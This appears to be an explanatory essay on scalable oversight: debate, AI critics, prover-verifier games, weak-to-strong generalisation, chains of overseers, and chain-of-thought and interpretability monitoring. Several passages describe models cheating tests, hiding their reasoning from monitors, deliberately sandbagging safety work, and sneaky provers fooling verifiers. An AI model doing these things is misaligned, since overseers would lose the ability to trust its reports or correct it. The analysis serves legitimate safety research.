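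People also have weaknesses that a trained debater could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged debates where one side's argument played on a cognitive bias. Of the 188 judgements that did not rely on inconsistencies in the debate, 119 (63%) favoured the biased side, compared with two of the eight that did. This suggests that telling judges to look for contradictions might help, but eight cases are far too few to be sure. Noticing the bias seemed to make no difference, since people who mentioned it favoured the biased side about as often as people who did not.

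### When the last step needs judgement

Splitting a question in half ten times is useful only if the judge can settle the part that remains. In a calculation, that part might be a multiplication, but in a safety assessment it might be whether a model's good behaviour in a test shows what it would do in real use.

Suppose people judge 99% of the steps in an argument correctly, but nearly everyone gets the other 1% wrong. In an argument of 1,024 steps, they would misjudge about ten. If a dishonest debater makes a mistake at random, an honest opponent can expose it 99% of the time. But a debater that has learned in training which steps people misjudge can put its false step among those ten and win almost every time.

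The honest debater could respond by splitting the misjudged step again. This might work if people are wrong because the step combines too many things. Someone who misreads a graph with five interacting factors might correctly answer five simpler questions about it. Splitting the step would not work if the mistake comes from an assumption that people also rely on in every smaller question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope debate could treat precise and fuzzy claims differently. Debaters would have to prove mathematical claims in Lean, where one wrong step invalidates the argument, and would use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A research project usually contains both kinds of claim. But a conclusion based on many experiments is not stable if they all share an assumption that could be false.

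Debate gives debaters a reason to look for that assumption, because they can win by pointing it out, but two copies of the same model may both miss it. Using different models might help, though nobody has shown that their oversights differ enough.

Even if a debater finds the assumption, there may be no evidence about whether it is true. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who shows that a question cannot yet be answered. Suppose Alice says that a model is safe, and Bob replies that all the evidence depends on the model being unable to recognise tests, which nobody has checked. Bob should win, although he has not shown that the model is dangerous. The company would then know which experiment to run, but it could not learn the result from another debate.

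## Supervising through weaker models and AI assistants

People can ask one AI system to help them check another's work, rather than judge a debate between two systems. Premise 5 is that no such help is enough. Researchers have tested versions of this claim since 2022.

### People with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave people questions they often got wrong on their own and a chat assistant that also made frequent mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words that people had five minutes to read. Participants had no sure way to tell when the assistant was wrong, much like someone supervising a more capable system.

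| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than either people or the model alone. This is unusual, since in the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The participants here tested the assistant by asking it for facts and definitions before showing it the question, restarting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and requesting quotations that they could look up in the story.

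The experiment was small, with four people's answers on each task after the researchers excluded one person per task who had beaten the model unaided. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which someone supervising new research could not do. But they hardly improved between the first and second halves of the task, so this feedback probably does not explain the gain.

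More seriously, the assistant made people too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. At 99% confidence, the group's weighted vote was right only 81% of the time.

Newer assistants do not always help. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were about as accurate after consulting a single AI adviser as before.

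### AI critics

An assistant may be more useful if it only looks for mistakes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes a model trained to criticise summaries. People noticed flaws much more often when they could read its critiques.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to critique computer code. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. Training rewarded the critic for writing the kind of critique they preferred. Critics trained without planted bugs were much worse.

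The finished critic caught far more of the planted bugs than paid code reviewers did, though the reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each example and typically had five years' experience with the programming language. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely have beaten the critic. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques listed more real bugs and more imaginary ones. When people worked with the critic, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, because they deleted comments that looked wrong. People can therefore improve the work of a critic that is better than they are at finding bugs.

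False alarms become a bigger problem when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs contain a serious fault. A critic catches nine of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 990, or about 50 programs. Only nine of its roughly 59 warnings are real, so a reviewer who checks them all will find no serious fault about 85% of the time and may start to dismiss warnings without looking.

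McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who read the critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers called flawless. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but the result still shows that the first raters had missed real faults.

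The code in these tests was short, and the bugs were mostly easy to point to. A mistake in a research project may be spread over many files, or be an assumption that no single file contains.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can train a system to write work that is easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually made little sense to a reader. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as before, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

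To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues repeated a cycle of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
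3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new sneaky solutions, so the old tricks stop working.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so got 75 for the father's age. A checker can catch the first mistake with a calculator, but has to reread the question to catch the second.

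Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Only the small model had served as a checker in training, so making solutions easier for a weak model to check also made them easier for people to check. This is good evidence against premise 5, although the problems were simple and the researchers needed to know the right answers in advance.

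The readable solutions were correct less often, and the method achieved only half the improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. Developers call this loss a legibility tax, and a company competing to build the best research system might refuse to accept it.

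Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem in any way it can, and the other, a translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to do both jobs was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

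A translation can also be correct without describing how the solver reached its answer. A reader who wants the age of Shawna's father only needs to know that he is 45. But the solver's reasoning matters a lot when people want to know why a system recommended one experiment over another, because the translator could write a good justification unrelated to the real reason.

The verifier also has to be capable enough. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work, though poor training settings could also explain the failure. If they are right, readable solutions will help people only until the gap in ability between them and the AI becomes too large.

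### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Alternatively, a strong model might learn the right lesson from poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) posed this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and Anthropic later gave it to copies of Claude. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was several years older, and compared it with a version trained on correct labels.

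Since GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from text, the labels only had to indicate which task it should do.

Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 restaurant reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 200 wrong, and a strong model is then trained on those labels. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule predicts them. The easiest pattern for the strong model to learn is the difference between praise and complaint, which it can already recognise, so its accuracy may be well above 80%. But if the 200 mistakes are all sarcastic reviews labelled by their literal meaning, that pattern is also easy to learn, and the strong model may label sarcastic reviews the same way.

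The results depended heavily on the task. On standard language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. The strong models recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task closer to what supervisors do.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not work everywhere, and it relies on the strong model's answers being right.

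Without this change, the strong model copied some of its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and training, we would expect it to imitate its supervisor perfectly and perform no better. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the weak model has to be fairly good and that the strong one should not train on its labels for too long.

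Human errors may be easier for a model to copy than GPT-2's errors. Future models will have read vast amounts of human writing, so they will probably be good at predicting what a person would think, even when that person is wrong. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human mistakes are systematic, as in the sarcasm example. The experiment was also easier because GPT-4 had read text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas nobody has written the answers to new research questions.

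Researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only if they have the correct labels. A company that trains a model on its employees' judgements of unsolved problems would not know whether it had recovered 80% of the gap or 10%.

### Chains of overseers

If one step from a weak supervisor to a strong system is too large, people could take several smaller ones. They would supervise a slightly more capable model, use it to supervise the next, and continue until they reached the strong system. Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models helped with chess puzzles, but hardly with language tests and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

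Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out how likely such a chain is to succeed. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or detect an opponent, and gave each model ratings like those of chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

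An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if its rating equals its opponent's, and about a 9% chance if it is 400 points behind. But a model that is 400 points weaker in general may be more or less than 400 points behind in a particular game. In debate, for example, more capable models were better judges but not better at persuading a judge. In the game about hidden faults in code, greater ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

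From these patterns, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of successful oversight when the final opponent is 400 points more capable in general:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a secret opponent in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story | 9.4% |

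Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. The estimates already assume the best number of steps for each game, so adding steps would not raise them.

A chain succeeds only if every step does. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With ten such steps, the chance falls to 35%. Each of the ten steps would have to succeed about 99% of the time to bring it back to 90%.

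However, shorter steps are also easier. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, and must supervise a system 600 points more capable. Each extra point of a player's general ability adds one point to that player's rating in the game, on either side.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
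| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | 81% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 40% |

Three steps work best here and nearly double the chance of success. But if the overseer had no advantage against an equal opponent, one step would have about a 3% chance of success and two steps only 2%. Chains therefore help when checking is easier than deceiving, and premise 4 also depends on whether it is.

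These calculations treat the steps as independent. If every model in the chain learned from similar data, they could all fail because of the same blind spot, and testing each step separately might not reveal it. The opponents were also ordinary models following instructions to deceive, in games much simpler than research. The exact percentages are weak evidence about a real laboratory, but a company that plans to use a chain should explain why each step would be so reliable.

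### Reading a model's written reasoning

Overseeing a system is easier if overseers can see how it reached its decision. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it will make a test pass without fixing the program, another model can read this and flag it.

A weaker model can monitor a stronger one by reading its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to watch o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, for cheating on programming tasks. This worked well, and reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at o3-mini's actions and results. The monitor did not have to solve the task, because the stronger model had written down what it was doing.

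The method depends on a model having no incentive to hide its reasoning. Developers therefore try to base rewards and penalties only on the result of the reasoning, not on the reasoning itself. If they penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it might learn to cheat without mentioning the plan, a risk that Baker and colleagues call obfuscation. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then wrongly think that the model had improved.

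Developers have sometimes broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders that influenced rewards could see the written reasoning of some recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has also graded reasoning by accident. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of its own case. Such accidents do not always ruin monitoring, but they show that the rule is hard to follow even for companies that want to.

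Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". This monitoring had been OpenAI's main way to check whether its alignment methods worked, but in September 2026 Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

Pachocki gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

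The second reason is that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor, Sol, at controlling its reasoning and at working without any, which makes monitoring substantially less effective, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI had earlier described models' difficulty controlling their reasoning as reassuring, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable. But a supervisor who depends on written reasoning depends on a feature that developers could lose as they make models more capable.

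### Looking inside the model

If models stop writing out their reasoning, monitors could examine their internal activity instead. This activity is a long list of numbers that people can't understand without translation. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that have direct access to both these numbers and the written reasoning.

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argues that developers can build AI assistants that are superhuman at supervision without being superhuman in general. The assistants would need a lot of training data, and Steinhardt thinks supervision tasks can supply it, because many of them involve a long search for something that is easy to confirm. For example, it may take millions of attempts to find a question that makes a chatbot give dangerous advice, but anyone can recognise the advice as dangerous once they see it.

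The same approach works for some of a network's internal activity. An assistant might claim that one part of the network responds to dates. A second model uses that description to predict when the part will be active on new text, and software compares the prediction with the part's actual activity. Training can then reward accurate descriptions without asking people which ones sound plausible. Transluce used this method to train a small eight-billion-parameter model, which described such parts better than GPT-4.

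This is a good answer to the claim that an assistant has to be as capable as the system it examines. But the method is weakest where people most need help, such as when a system deliberately does poor work on safety research or cheats in a way that fools expert programmers. People could not easily confirm an assistant's accusations in these cases, so they would have trouble rewarding correct ones. Steinhardt hopes that assistants can break such cases into simpler claims that people can verify. Iterated amplification relies on the same hope, and both are weak when the fault lies in how the parts combine.

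A system trained to satisfy its overseer may learn to fool it. Developers could use the AI assistant only for audits and keep its verdicts out of training. The system would have fewer chances to learn to fool the assistant, but developers would lose a way to correct the faults the assistant finds.

Anthropic already uses monitors that work by translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that such translation is proving workable, while a complete account of how a model works has been hard to achieve. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they are useful as an additional check, particularly if they fail in different situations from the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

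### Whether this is still human supervision

In the methods described so far, AI systems do most of the checking and people may see only a summary, which raises the question of whether people are still supervising. A pilot landing in fog by instruments is still flying the plane without seeing the runway, but the pilot knows from thousands of landings that the instruments work, and can abandon the landing if two of them disagree.

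People can supervise an AI research system through assistants if they have good reason to trust what the assistants report and can act on it in time. A manager who approves whatever a monitor passes, and would not notice if the monitor stopped working, is not really supervising.

People therefore need to know how often their assistants miss faults. They can measure this by planting faults, as they can with human reviewers, but it takes many tests. If an assistant finds all of 300 planted faults, people can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults like those. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

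The planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose an assistant catches 95% of the faults people know how to plant, but only 10% of a kind nobody has thought of. If 20 of 100 real faults are of the second kind, it will catch two of those and 76 of the other 80. Its real success rate is then 78%, although it scored 95% in tests.

Using more assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. If two assistants each miss 10% of faults, together they miss 1% when their misses are unrelated and 10% when they miss the same ones. In Anthropic's August study, Claude checked research by other copies of Claude, so people would need evidence that the checker did not miss the same faults as the copies that did the research, or share their tendency to overlook cheating.

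People also need access to the original evidence behind an assistant's report, such as the line of code or the experimental record, and a way to stop the system without the assistant's approval. People can check these safeguards without being able to do the research. For instance, an engineer who doesn't understand the theorem a system is trying to prove can still confirm that the system cannot edit its own logs.

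### Who supervises the assistants

One objection is that assistants only move the problem. If a system is too capable for people to check, an assistant good enough to check it may also be too capable for people to check. People would then need a second assistant to check the first, and so on without end.

A sequence of checkers can end with one that people can examine themselves if each checker is simpler than the one before. Mathematicians trust a proof of 17.4 million lines because a small program checks each step, and people can examine that program. GPT-4o monitoring o3-mini is a weaker example, because nobody understands GPT-4o the way programmers understand a proof checker. People have to rely on GPT-4o's record as a monitor, and a good record with one model does not guarantee that it will work with the next.

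Another reply is that people don't have to trust an assistant whose findings they can verify. If a critic reports that a program deletes the wrong file, a programmer can run the program and see. This works even if the critic is dishonest or nobody understands how it found the bug. It stops the regress for every fault that is easy to confirm once pointed out, and it is the strongest reason to think that premise 5 is false for a lot of research.

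When an assistant reports that it found no faults, nobody can verify this by looking at one line of code, because the assistant may have missed a fault or chosen not to mention it. Yet a company deciding whether to deploy a powerful model wants this kind of report. It can ask several different assistants to search, reward them for any fault they can demonstrate, and plant faults to check that they are still looking. If they find all the planted faults and nothing else, the model probably has no faults like the planted ones.
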